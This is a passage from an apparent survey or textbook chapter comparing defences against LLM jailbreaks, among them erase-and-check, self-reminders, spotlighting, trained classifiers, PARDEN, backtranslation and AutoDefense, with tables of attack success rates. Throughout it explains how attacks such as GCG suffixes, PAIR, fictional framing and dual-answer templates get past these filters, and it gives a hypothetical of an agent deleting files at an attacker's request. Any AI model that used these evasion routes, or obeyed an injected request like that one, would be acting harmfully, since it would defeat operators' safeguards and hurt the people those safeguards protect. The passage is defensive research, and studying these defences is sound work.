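*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, which, unlike the defences described so far, offers a guarantee, though only for a narrow class of attacks. The method needs a safety filter h that labels text as harmful or harmless. In its simplest form, it deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit of d, and applies h to the full prompt and each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if h flags any of them.

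Suppose an attacker sends q + s, where q is a harmful request and s is a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is exactly q, so if h flags q, the system blocks the prompt, whatever s contains. If h flags 95 of 100 plain harmful requests, the system therefore still blocks at least 95 of them when an attacker adds suffixes of up to d tokens.

The certificate covers only harmful requests with added tokens. It gives no assurance about harmless prompts or about suffixes longer than d. It also does not cover the old painter prompt, which does not contain the question "How do I mix purple paint?", so no deletion can isolate it. After the deletions, h still has to recognise a scene about plums as a request for the recipe.

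A longer limit also causes more false alarms on harmless prompts, because h checks more versions and a single flagged version blocks the prompt. If h wrongly flagged 1% of versions, independently, then 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors tend to occur together, since neighbouring versions are nearly identical, but Kumar and colleagues still found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as the limit rose. They name running time as the main limitation.

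Checking takes too long when the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. A prompt of 27 tokens, up to 20 of them adversarial, has about 134 million versions to check instead of 21. In practice, testers have to check a sample of these versions. Jeong and colleagues tried 20 random patterns that each removed up to two tokens, so the certificate no longer applies. The table shows the range of attack success rates they found for GCG and three attacks derived from it.

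| Defence | Tokens at the end of the request | Tokens spread through the request |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% |
| Erase-and-check, from the end | 0% | 52–66% |
| Erase-and-check, random positions | 22–38% | 64–82% |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 30–44% | 86–96% |
| SmoothLLM, inserted characters | 18–32% | 66–82% |
| SmoothLLM, overwritten patch | 24–52% | 64–80% |
| Llama Guard 3 (trained classifier) | 10–16% | 12–24% |

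Erase-and-check, when erasing from the end of the prompt, blocked every attack that placed its adversarial tokens there, but failed on more than half of the requests when the tokens were elsewhere. The paper describes erase-and-check as achieving the largest reduction overall, but the perplexity filter did better in the paper's own figures.

### Reminders and marked text

Some defences add text to the user's prompt without changing the original wording. A self-reminder surrounds the prompt with instructions to answer responsibly. Related methods put a few example refusals before the prompt or, in goal prioritisation, tell the model to rank safety above helpfulness. All of these methods assume that the guarded model can recognise a harmful request and only needs prompting to refuse it.

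Yin and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-72B. They fixed the attack prompts in advance, using 100 GCG prompts computed directly on a model, 100 GCG prompts transferred from elsewhere, and the 82 PAIR prompts. The harmless prompts were 805 ordinary instructions and 775 that look suspicious.

| Added text | GCG, computed directly | GCG, transferred | PAIR | Ordinary instructions refused | Suspicious-looking ones refused |
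|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% | 45.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Self-reminder, original | 4% | 3% | 24.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-reminder, optimised | 3% | 3% | 20.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Examples of refusals | 4% | 5% | 48.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Goal prioritisation | 1% | 1% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Few GCG prompts worked on this model even without a defence, so the GCG columns are little help in judging the defences. In the PAIR column, the reminders roughly halved the attack's success rate with a small rise in false refusals, and goal prioritisation stopped nearly all of the prompts. These are the best results so far for a simple defence against fluent jailbreaks, and they needed no second model.

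Results for goal prioritisation may not carry over to other models. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 33 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, with 22 kinds of attack and a judge that scored compliance from 0 to 10. The average score on malicious prompts fell only from 6.65 to 5.98, and the share of responses scoring 8 or more rose from 49.8% to 54.8%. On harmless questions, where a high score means a useful answer, the average fell from 8.62 to 5.70. This is probably because many of these models are much smaller than Qwen2.5-72B and follow a long safety instruction less reliably.

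Spotlighting defends against prompt injection by marking text that comes from outside documents. The system puts delimiters around the document, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole text, and tells the model never to follow instructions in the marked text. This gives the model some separation between rules and data, which a single token sequence lacks.

Spotlighting does not transfer easily to jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and a chatbot that ignored all instructions in the user's message would be useless. It can still protect a chatbot that summarises web pages, though Nasr and colleagues broke it and other defences with repeated attacks.

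### Trained prompt classifiers

A trained prompt classifier learns from labelled examples which prompts to block. Unlike a perplexity filter, it can respond to meaning, so in principle it can recognise the old painter prompt as a request for the recipe. It needs examples that resemble the attacks it will face, but attackers can keep inventing new wordings.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three such classifiers against an attacker that learns during the attack. The attacking model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes eight prompts for a harmful request, receives a score for each response and updates its weights before writing the next eight. It repeats this for 15 rounds, or 120 prompts, then returns to its original weights for the next request. PAIR also learns from failed prompts, but only by keeping them in its conversation, without updating its weights. If the classifier blocks a prompt,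 the attacker receives an empty response and a low score, so it learns to evade both the classifier and the model it guards.

For comparison, the researchers gave an attacker with fixed weights the same 120 attempts. The guarded model was Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt classifier | One attempt | 120 attempts, fixed attacker | 120 attempts, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 64.5% | 77.5% |
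| Llama Guard 3 | 6.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 4.5% | 45.5% | 59.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 6.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% |

The classifiers removed between a third and a half of the successes when the attacker had one attempt, but less than a third when it had 120, even if it learned nothing between attempts. Learning raised the attacker's success rate by 12.5 to 13.5 percentage points with a classifier and by 13 points without one. The classifiers therefore became less effective mostly because the attacker could try repeatedly, and its ability to learn did not weaken them much further.

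The absolute rates are probably too high, because the attacker trained on scores from the same classifier that decided success. When Hu and colleagues had a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge a run without a prompt classifier, the learning attacker's success rate fell from 66.0% to 45.5%. This should distort the comparison between rows less, since all four used the same measure.

False refusals are harder to measure reliably. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 stopped every PAIR prompt, but the system refused 71% of ordinary instructions, and with Llama Guard 3 it refused 83%. Llama Guard 4 reduced this to 10% but let PAIR succeed on 22% of requests. Reš and colleagues saw a similar collapse on harmless questions with Llama Guard, and they warn that thresholds and implementation may be responsible. That warning is sensible, because no operator would deploy a classifier that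 blocked four in five ordinary instructions. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how Llama Guard performs when properly configured.

### Two designs from 2026

Reš and colleagues built AlcaTRAz, which, like SmoothLLM, makes small changes to a prompt to break jailbreaks, but chooses them with a learned rule instead of at random. The rule inserts punctuation before, after or around words at fixed relative positions in the prompt. It could turn the paint question into something like "How do I [mix" purple paint/;~?", which a person can still read. Since the rule is deterministic, each prompt needs one rewrite and one run of the guarded model.

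The researchers found the rule with genetic programming, which evolves candidate programs. They started with 50 random rules, applied them to 230 training prompts and scored each rule by how far it reduced harmful compliance, with a small penalty for length. They then swapped parts between the best rules and mutated them over 105 generations. The score did not include harmless prompts, so only the length penalty and a limit on how much punctuation a rule could insert protected them.

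Across the 33 models, AlcaTRAz lowered the average compliance score on malicious prompts from 6.65 to 4.48 and the share of responses scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%. Scores on short factual questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35. The defence worked best against prompts disguised with methods such as ciphers, where the median compliance score fell from 9 to 2. An attack that finds its suffix by random search still had a median score of 8. In rare cases, a model refused the original prompt but answered the version altered with punctuation.

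Reš and colleagues did not compare the learned rule with random punctuation of the same length, so the benefit of the search itself is unknown. All their attack prompts were written without knowledge of the defence. They do not claim that the defence resists attackers who know the rule and optimise against it, and they expect such attacks to be a serious weakness.

Yin and colleagues' DoubtProbe runs two checks on the prompt at once. In the structural check, one model call breaks the prompt into a list of its contents, a second reconstructs the prompt from the list alone, and a third compares the reconstruction with the original. If a jailbreak scatters its request across pieces of code, the list will probably miss something and the reconstruction will be vaguer. In the semantic check, a model reads the original prompt and decides whether it is harmful. DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either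 check fails.

Both checks run while the guarded model generates its response, and the system withholds the response until they finish. This adds only about 5% to the response time, but the model may produce harmful text before the checks detect an attack.

On the fixed prompts, DoubtProbe reduced the success rate of both sets of GCG prompts from 7% to 0% and that of PAIR from 45.1% to 4.9%, while refusing 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of suspicious-looking ones. PAIR succeeded on 34.2% of requests with the structural check alone and 4.9% with the semantic check alone, so the structural check added no further protection against PAIR. A fluent story survives being listed and reconstructed, but the model that performs the semantic check reads the prompt and can recognise its purpose. The structural check did help with requests hidden in code, where it cut the success rate from 8.7%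 to 0.1%. Older, handwritten role-play templates still succeeded 24.9% of the time.

Yin and colleagues claim their defence resists attackers who can send any text but see only the final answer. The claim does not cover prompt injection, attacks through images, or attackers with access to the weights or the defence's internal verdicts. To test attackers who adapt within those limits, they ran three automated attacks live against the full system with 100 harmful requests. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 4% of the requests, PAIR on 10%, and AutoDAN-GA, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, on 22%.

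## Defences that judge only the response

A response-level filter acts only after the guarded model has answered, so the operator pays to generate every response, including those the filter withholds. But the filter only has to detect prohibited content in the response, without interpreting a prompt that contains a gibberish suffix or disguises the request as a story.

### Asking whether a text is harmful

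The simplest design asks a language model a fixed question about the response. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) gave a model each response with the question "Does the following text contain harmful content" and told it to answer yes or no. The filter needs no training and no access to weights. The judging model can be a fresh copy of the guarded model, as in Bayoumi and colleagues' output check, so it never sees the conversation in which the attacker got the original to comply.

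Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and had both models judge them. They also varied whether the judging question came before or after the response.

| Judging model | Source of responses | Harmful responses flagged (text first) | Harmless responses flagged (question first) | Harmless responses flagged (text first) |
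|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Llama 2 flagged harmless text far less often when the text came before the question. When the question came first, it flagged even instructions for opening a spreadsheet.

The paper concludes that the filter reduces attack success to "virtually 0", but the evidence is weak. With 50 samples, an observed detection rate of 98% is compatible with a true rate of about 89%. The researchers also selected explicitly harmful responses from Llama 2 by hand, which removed the borderline cases. They obtained the harmful responses by giving Llama 2 the opening of a compliant answer and by presenting requests to GPT-3.5 as hypothetical or fictional. They also tried GCG, but their search did not converge, so the experiment provides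 no evidence about gradient suffixes.

Li, Hou and colleagues (*EvoDefense*, 2026) later tested the same defence against GCG, PAIR and TAP on 320 harmful requests. They wrote the attack prompts against the undefended models and reused them with the filter in place. The last column gives the share of harmless instructions on which an evaluating model preferred the system's answer to an older OpenAI model's. Each cell shows the rate without the filter, then with it.

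| Guarded model | GCG success | PAIR success | TAP success | Harmless answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66.9% → 49.7% | 53.8% → 32.5% | 50.9% → 34.7% | 72.2% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.1% → 41.9% | 52.2% → 33.1% | 58.8% → 37.5% | 92.6% → 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1% → 10.9% | 26.6% → 13.8% | 14.1% → 12.5% | 80.7% → 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not run | 30.6% → 24.4% | 29.1% → 22.2% | 98.4% → 95.2% |
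| GPT-5 | not run | 13.1% → 5.9% | 15.6% → 5.9% | 97.6% → 96.8% |

The filter missed most of the successful attacks on Vicuna and also ruined many harmless answers. On GPT-5, it stopped more than half of the successful attacks and ruined almost no harmless answers. This is probably because each model judged its own responses, and GPT-5 is a much better judge than Vicuna. But the filter stopped only about a fifth to a quarter of the successful attacks on Gemini 3 Flash, which is also a capable model.

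The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. When Li and colleagues added the filter to Llama 3, the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves fluent prompts, rose from 5.0% to 37.8%. The filter can only withhold responses, so it cannot have caused this rise, and something else must have differed between the two runs.

Other researchers report better results. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) found that models could accurately identify unsafe text even with an adversarial suffix that made Llama Guard and commercial moderation services fail. Implementations also differ in what they show the judge. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a version that shows the judge the user's query as well as the response, which makes it an exchange classifier.

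### Moderation classifiers

An operator can also filter responses with a classifier that a company has trained to detect harmful content. The OpenAI Moderation API, for example, scores text for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reads the user's message even when its task is to judge the response, so it is an exchange classifier by design. It is a Llama 2 7B model trained on about 10,000 labelled prompts and responses. It receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories violated. An operator can leave out the prompt and use it as a response-level filter, but it then lacks information it had in training.

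A classifier can detect only the kinds of unsafe text that its categories cover. Inan and colleagues compared how well the two classifiers judged responses, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of unsafe texts in the sample.

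| Category of response | Llama Guard | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.835 | 0.725 |
| Criminal planning | 0.933 | 0.625 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.716 | 0.060 |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 0.922 | 0.067 |

If the test set had the same mix of categories as the full dataset, random guessing would have scored about 0.03 on weapons and 0.08 on drugs. OpenAI's classifier therefore did hardly better than chance on weapons and no better on drugs. It had no category for either, while Llama Guard was trained on data labelled with the same categories as the test. The comparison is weak evidence of which classifier is better in general, but it shows that a response filter can process a harmful answer in full and still release it because its policy doesn't cover the subject.

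Newer versions of Llama Guard help defend against current attacks. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, applied to responses, cut an iterative attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 86% to 28%.

### PARDEN: asking the model to repeat its response

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) argue in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* that asking a safety-trained model a yes-or-no question about whether a response is harmful makes poor use of its training. Safety training teaches the model to refuse to write harmful text, which is a different task from classifying it. They therefore ask the model to repeat its response, and treat a failure to do so as a sign that the response is harmful.

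GCG exploits a model's tendency to continue once it has begun with "Sure". In the repetition step, the model sees the whole response before it writes anything. When the paint chatbot is told to repeat the painter's speech, it should notice the recipe and apologise instead.

Let R(y) be the model's attempt to repeat the response y. The filter is

f(y) = 1 if BLEU(y, R(y)) < t, and 0 otherwise

BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Identical texts score 1, and the threshold t allows for small copying errors. Harmless responses scored 0.946 on average and harmful ones 0.435, because a refusal has little in common with the original text. If the repetition passes, the user gets the original y and never sees the copying errors.

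Zhang and colleagues tested PARDEN with Llama 2 7B on 484 harmful and 552 harmless responses. With thresholds set so that both PARDEN and the yes-or-no question detected 90% of the harmful responses, the question flagged 24.8% of the harmless ones and PARDEN flagged 2.0%. In another test, Claude 2.1 judged insults and threats that it had written itself. The question caught 69.2% of them with 2.7% false alarms, and PARDEN caught 90.0% with 1.1%.

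Repeating a long response takes a lot of computation, but the model can stop after about 60 tokens. It still reads the whole response first. Stopping early gave slightly better results than full repetition because copying errors build up in long texts.

The researchers drew attack prompts from GCG and from a gradient attack that produces readable text. These attacks succeeded on only 60 of 520 requests, so they also inserted the start of a compliant answer into the model's turn, which an ordinary chatbot user usually can't do. The results therefore rest largely on responses that neither attack could have produced alone.

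PARDEN also depends on the judging model's safety training. Mistral-7B, which had little, would repeat almost anything. In four of five comparisons with Mistral as the judge, a threshold strict enough to catch 90% of harmful responses also flagged every harmless one. With better judges, PARDEN still missed some harmful responses, such as fake product reviews, which are harmful only because of what the user means to do with them.

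### Backtranslation: guessing the request

A model that refuses a plain request may fail to recognise the same request inside a jailbreak. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use the response to recover the plain version:

1. The guarded model L answers the user's prompt, giving y = L(x). If y is already a refusal, the user gets a stock refusal.
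2. A second model, B, reads y and guesses the request that led to it, giving x̂ = B(y). If several requests fit, B should choose the most harmful.
3. The system checks whether x̂ fits the response. It computes the average log-probability that L assigns to each of the first 150 tokens of y, given x̂. If the average is below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token, it discards the guess and releases y.
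4. Otherwise, L answers x̂. If L refuses, the system withholds y. If L complies, the user gets the original y.

For the painter's speech, B should guess something like "How do I mix purple paint?" The chatbot refuses to answer that question, so the user never sees the speech.

Wang and colleagues' method is a response-level filter. It blocks y exactly when x̂ = B(y) fits y and L refuses x̂, a rule that does not include the attacker's prompt x. Wang and colleagues group the method with paraphrasing and SmoothLLM because all three run the model on a cleaned-up prompt, but those two work directly on x.

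The paper compares backtranslation with paraphrasing and with a "response check", in which the guarded model rates its own response for harm from 1 to 10. The tests used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the response the highest harm rating. Rows marked "stored" use attack prompts from a run against the undefended model. In rows marked "live", PAIR attacked the defended system and could revise its prompts in response. The table shows attack success rates, converted from the paper's defence success rates.

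| Attack | Guarded model | No defence | Paraphrasing | Response check | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, stored | Llama 2 13B | 34% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, stored | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 16% | 70% | 2% |
| PAIR, stored | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 22% | 34% | 12% |
| PAIR, stored | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| PAIR, stored | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 20% | 68% | 6% |
| PAIR, live | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 36% | 54% | 24% |
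| PAIR, live | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 46% | 32% | 6% |
| PAIR, live | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 96% | 94% | 44% |

These are the strongest early results for a response-level filter against GCG and PAIR themselves. On Vicuna, the response check let through 70% of stored GCG prompts and backtranslation let through 2%, although both read only the response. A filter must therefore also present the response to the model in a form that the model handles well. Vicuna and Llama 2 rated harm poorly, giving high scores to most harmless responses. To avoid blocking these, Wang and colleagues had to withhold only responses rated 10, which made the response check a weak competitor.

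Adding a single example refusal to the prompt, a prompt-level defence, cut the success rate of stored PAIR attacks on GPT-3.5 to 2%, compared with 12% for backtranslation. On Vicuna, backtranslation did better, cutting the rate to 6%, while the example refusal left it at 30%.

The defence made answers to harmless requests somewhat worse and slower. On a 10-point quality scale, the average score fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. Without the check in step 3, Vicuna's score fell to 6.11, because B's guesses sometimes had little to do with the response. The average time per harmless request on Vicuna rose from 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' hardware, or to 50 seconds when L wrote only the first 20 tokens of its answer to x̂, which is usually enough to show whether L is refusing.

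The method assumes that L refuses plain harmful requests. It also needs B to understand the response, so Wang and colleagues expect it to have trouble with responses in cipher. They did not test gradient attacks optimised against the defended system, because it makes several model calls and so has no simple probability for the search to maximise.

### AutoDefense: three steps and up to three agents

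Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, combine a direct judgement with a guess at the request. The system places the response in a template with OpenAI's usage policy, and one or more language models then work through three steps:

1. **Intention analysis.** What is this text for? The painter's speech is a piece of fiction, but it teaches the reader to mix purple.
2. **Prompt inference.** Which plain requests could have produced it? Candidates include "How do I mix purple paint?" and "Write a scene about a painter and an apprentice."
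3. **Judgement.** Given the intention and the possible requests, does the text break the policy? If so, the user gets a refusal.

Zeng and colleagues deliberately leave out the attacker's prompt because it could mislead the judging models too. They expect the plain requests in step 2 to trigger the models' safety training, much as in backtranslation. Here, though, the judge uses the inferred request only as evidence, and no model answers it.

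AutoDefense therefore also fits the definition of a response-level filter. Step 1 computes an intention i from the response y, step 2 computes a set of requests P from y and i, and step 3 computes a verdict from y, i and P. The verdict can vary between runs, but because i and P are themselves derived from y, the probability of each verdict depends only on the response.

The steps can run in one model call or several, which the paper calls agents. With one agent, a model is given all three steps and reasons through them in one answer. With two, an analyser does the first two steps and a judge does the third. With three, each agent does one step. A coordinator passes messages between the agents and prompts each one to begin. Zeng and colleagues expected splitting the steps to help small models, which tend to skip steps in long instructions.

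The main test of AutoDefense used 390 harmful questions on 13 forbidden subjects and five GPT-3.5 responses to each. The attack was a hand-written template that forbids words common in refusals and tells the model to begin with "Certainly! Here is". AutoDefense used Llama 2 13B to judge the responses.

| Defence | What the defence reads or changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.74% |
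| OpenAI Moderation API | Response | 53.79% |
| Self Defense | Response | 43.64% |
| Llama Guard | Response | 29.44% |
| Self-reminder | Adds text to the prompt | 22.31% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and response | 21.28% |
| AutoDefense, one agent | Response | 9.44% |
| AutoDefense, three agents | Response | 7.95% |

Response-level filters have both the worst and the best results in this table. The Moderation API stopped almost nothing, which fits its lack of categories for weapons and drugs. Llama Guard did better with the prompt than without it, as its training would suggest. A simple reminder in the prompt did better than three of the response-level filters.

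AutoDefense achieved most of its advantage with one agent. Using three agents instead of one lowered the attack success rate by only another 1.5 percentage points, so the policy and the step-by-step instructions probably matter more than the number of agents.

The policy may also have made the comparison uneven. GPT-4 judged which responses were harmful, using instructions that included OpenAI's policies. AutoDefense also used OpenAI's policy, whereas Self Defense checks only whether a text is "harmful". One of the forbidden questions was which stocks to buy for maximum returns. There is little reason to block a list of popular shares as harmful in the ordinary sense, but the policy provides one. AutoDefense's lead partly reflects this shared criterion.

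An appendix extends the tests to other attacks and guarded models. AIM, a role-play template, succeeded on 64.87% of requests against Vicuna-13B without a defence and 5.38% with the three-agent defence. On Mixtral, the original template's success rate fell from 40.77% to 9.84%. On GPT-3.5, the success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fiction, fell from 36% to 2%. These attacks all use fixed, hand-written templates. The paper does not test the defence against GCG or PAIR, but argues that the method of attack should matter little because AutoDefense never receives the prompt.

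### The choice of judge, false refusals and delay

Zeng and colleagues repeated the main test with nine different judging models. They measured false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions paired with safe responses.

| Judging model | Attack success: one agent | Attack success: three agents | False refusals: one agent | False refusals: three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
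| Llama 2 7B | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |
| Mixtral | 11.59% | 12.77% | 2.22% | 0.44% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33% | 22.31% | 37.84% | 2.40% |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.00% | 26.15% | 2.88% | 0.38% |
| Vicuna-33B | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |

Using three agents improved both rates for only two of the nine judges, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna-33B. For the others, the extra agents reduced one kind of error but increased the other. GPT-3.5 and Mistral became more lenient, while the smallest and largest Llama 2 models became stricter. The headline result of 7.95% comes from one of the two judges that improved on both rates, and the system still blocked about one in fifteen harmless responses with that judge.

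A larger judge was not reliably better. Llama 2 models stopped more attacks than Vicuna models of similar size, though the gap between the two 7B models was small with one agent. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. Vicuna's developers put little emphasis on safety when they built it from Llama models, and it often missed what was wrong with harmful text.

To reduce the 37.32% false refusal rate with Llama 2 7B, the researchers added Llama Guard as a fourth agent. Llama Guard normally needs the user's prompt, so they gave it each request from step 2 paired with the response. If it classified none of the pairs as unsafe, it sent that result to the judge. The false refusal rate fell to 6.80%, but attack success rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. Even with this exchange classifier, AutoDefense still judges only the response, since the requests Llama Guard reads are guesses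 based on that response.

These checks delay the answer. On a data-centre GPU with Llama 2 13B as the judge, AutoDefense took an average of 2.81 seconds with one agent, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three. This adds to the time the guarded model takes to respond, because the analysis starts only when the response is complete. Some classifiers shorten the wait by checking a response while the model is still generating it.

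### AutoDefense against other templates

Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, retested AutoDefense with GPT-3.5 as both the guarded model and the judge. They used the original template and two others from a public collection, BetterDan and JB, with 390 responses for each. GPT-4.1 labelled each response as harmful or not, based on both the prompt and the response.

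The paper uses "false positive" for a harmful response that gets through, which reverses the labels in the AutoDefense paper. The table uses neither set of labels.

| Template | Agents | Harmful responses released | Acceptable responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 27 of 200 |
| Original | 2 | 36 of 190 | 7 of 200 |
| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 2 of 200 |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 200 of 274 |
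| BetterDan | 2 | 29 of 116 | 26 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 3 of 274 |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 110 of 175 |
| JB | 2 | 82 of 215 | 40 of 175 |
| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 19 of 175 |

On the original template, three agents missed 22% of the harmful responses. Zeng and colleagues reported 25% with GPT-3.5 judging, so the two studies agree well. The miss rate was 27% for BetterDan but 65% for JB.

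One agent looks much safer mainly because it withheld 319 of the 390 JB responses. Wit and Pang also gave it a simpler instruction, without the intermediate steps in the original one-agent version, so their results don't isolate the effect of adding agents. The acceptable responses it blocked were answers to jailbreak prompts, and many were probably refusals. Blocking a refusal does the user little harm, so these errors shouldn't be treated as ordinary false refusals.

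Some of the misses come from disagreement over what counts as harm. When asked which programming languages people commonly use to write malware, GPT-3.5 named C, Python and a few others. GPT-4.1 labelled this response harmful, while every version of AutoDefense released it as factual. GPT-4.1 also erred in the other direction by accepting a list of pornographic websites.

Labelling does not explain the whole gap between JB and the other templates. JB tells the model to answer twice, first as ChatGPT and then as an unrestricted character. In one case, the first answer refused to explain how to hack an email account, and the second offered a phishing link to send to the victim. The three-agent system released the response. Wit and Pang suggest that the opening refusal misled the agents and that dividing the analysis between them may have lost the overall context. Although AutoDefense did not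 receive the JB prompt, the prompt still determined the form of the response it had to judge.

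## Why a response filter might not care how the attack was made

Jailbreak attacks mainly change the prompt, which AutoDefense never receives, so Zeng and colleagues expect the defence to work about equally well against all of them. Their argument needs four premises:

1. An attack succeeds only if the response y is harmful.
2. The filter reads only y. For a given y, the prompt x therefore cannot change the verdict: P(flag | x, y) = P(flag | y).
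3. Harmful responses obtained by different attacks look alike to the filter.
4. The filter recognises harmful responses.

Therefore, the filter removes a similar share of successful attacks, whatever the method.

| Premise | Why it might hold | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Success requires a harmful response | Definition of success | Harm that does not lie in the text of a response |
| 2. The filter reads only y | Construction of the filter | Any separate route by which the prompt reaches the filter |
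| 3. Harmful responses look alike | Only evidence can show it | An attack that changes the style, language or layout of the response |
| 4. The filter recognises them | Only evidence can show it, unless harm is an exact, known string | Subjects or wordings that the filter handles badly, and responses that make sense only with the prompt |

Let S_a be the success rate of attack a without a filter, and let m_a be the filter's miss rate, the share of that attack's harmful responses that it lets through. With the filter in place, the success rate is S_a × m_a.

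Under premise 2, the chance of releasing a particular response, m(y), does not depend on the prompt. The prompt can still affect m_a, the average of m(y) over the harmful responses that attack a obtains, because it affects which responses those are. If all attacks obtain similar responses (premise 3), m_a is about the same for every attack, and the filter multiplies each attack's success rate by about the same factor, m.

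A stronger form of premise 4 would make premise 3 unnecessary. If m(y) is at most 1% for every harmful response, then m_a is at most 1% for every attack, however odd its responses. If the filter only misses 1% on average, m_a could be much higher for some attacks, because an attack could produce mostly responses that the filter misses.

### An invented example

Suppose the operator of the paint chatbot has to choose between a response filter and a prompt filter. An attacker might add a gibberish suffix to the request (attack A), ask for a story (attack B), or ask the chatbot to write the recipe backwards (attack C). The numbers in the table are invented.

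| Attack | Model complies | Response filter misses | Success with response filter | Prompt filter misses | Success with prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gibberish suffix | 60% | 10% | 6% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B: fluent story | 90% | 10% | 9% | 95% | 85.5% |
| C: recipe written backwards | 80% | 60% | 48% | 50% | 40% |

The last column assumes that the prompts that pass the prompt filter are as likely to work as the ones it blocks.

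The prompt filter is ten times better than the response filter against attack A. But an attacker who knows about both A and B will use B, which succeeds 85.5% of the time against the prompt filter and 9% against the response filter. The response filter removes 90% of the successes of each attack, but B still succeeds more often than A because the model complies with it more often.

Attack C breaks premise 3. The response filter still never reads the prompt, but the prompt changes the form of the response, which raises the filter's miss rate from 10% to 60%. The prompt filter does slightly better here because the attacker has to ask for backwards writing visibly in the prompt.

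The prompt filter's uneven record in this example is realistic. When Xin and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on jailbreak prompts aimed at Mistral-7B, it flagged 100% of the prompts from the Adaptive attack but only 3% of those from CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a coding task with a function for decrypting it.

### What counts as success, and what the filter reads

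Researchers usually define success in a way that makes premise 1 true. Xin and colleagues define an attack as a search for a prompt P such that Judge(LLM(P), G) = 1, where G is the harmful goal. The judge receives only the response and the goal, so P affects the verdict only through the response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the kind of harm and the method of attack as separate dimensions, so any method can be tested with any harm. This separation is sensible for a benchmark, but it does not show that different methods produce similar-looking responses.

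The definition fails when harm does not come from the text of a response. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's files deletes them at an attacker's request and then replies "Done". A filter that checks that reply has nothing to detect. Maple and colleagues exclude tool-using systems and multi-turn conversations from their benchmark, so its definition of success does not need to cover such cases.

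Whether premise 2 holds depends on how the operator builds the system. An exchange classifier violates it by design, since it reads x as well as y. An operator could also violate it by accident, for instance by asking the guarded model to check its answer in the same conversation, where the jailbreak is still part of the input. A response that quotes the attacker's prompt does not violate premise 2, because the quotation is part of y, but such quotations make responses to different attacks look less alike, which weakens premise 3.

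### The Purple Problem: definition and enforcement

If harm is defined as an exact string, a filter can recognise it every time. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) use such a case in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, an earlier version of their paper on the word "purple", to distinguish two things every defence needs, a definition of unsafe output and a way of enforcing it.

Let D\* be the set of responses that really are unsafe, and D̂ the set that the defence treats as unsafe. An attack can then succeed in two ways:

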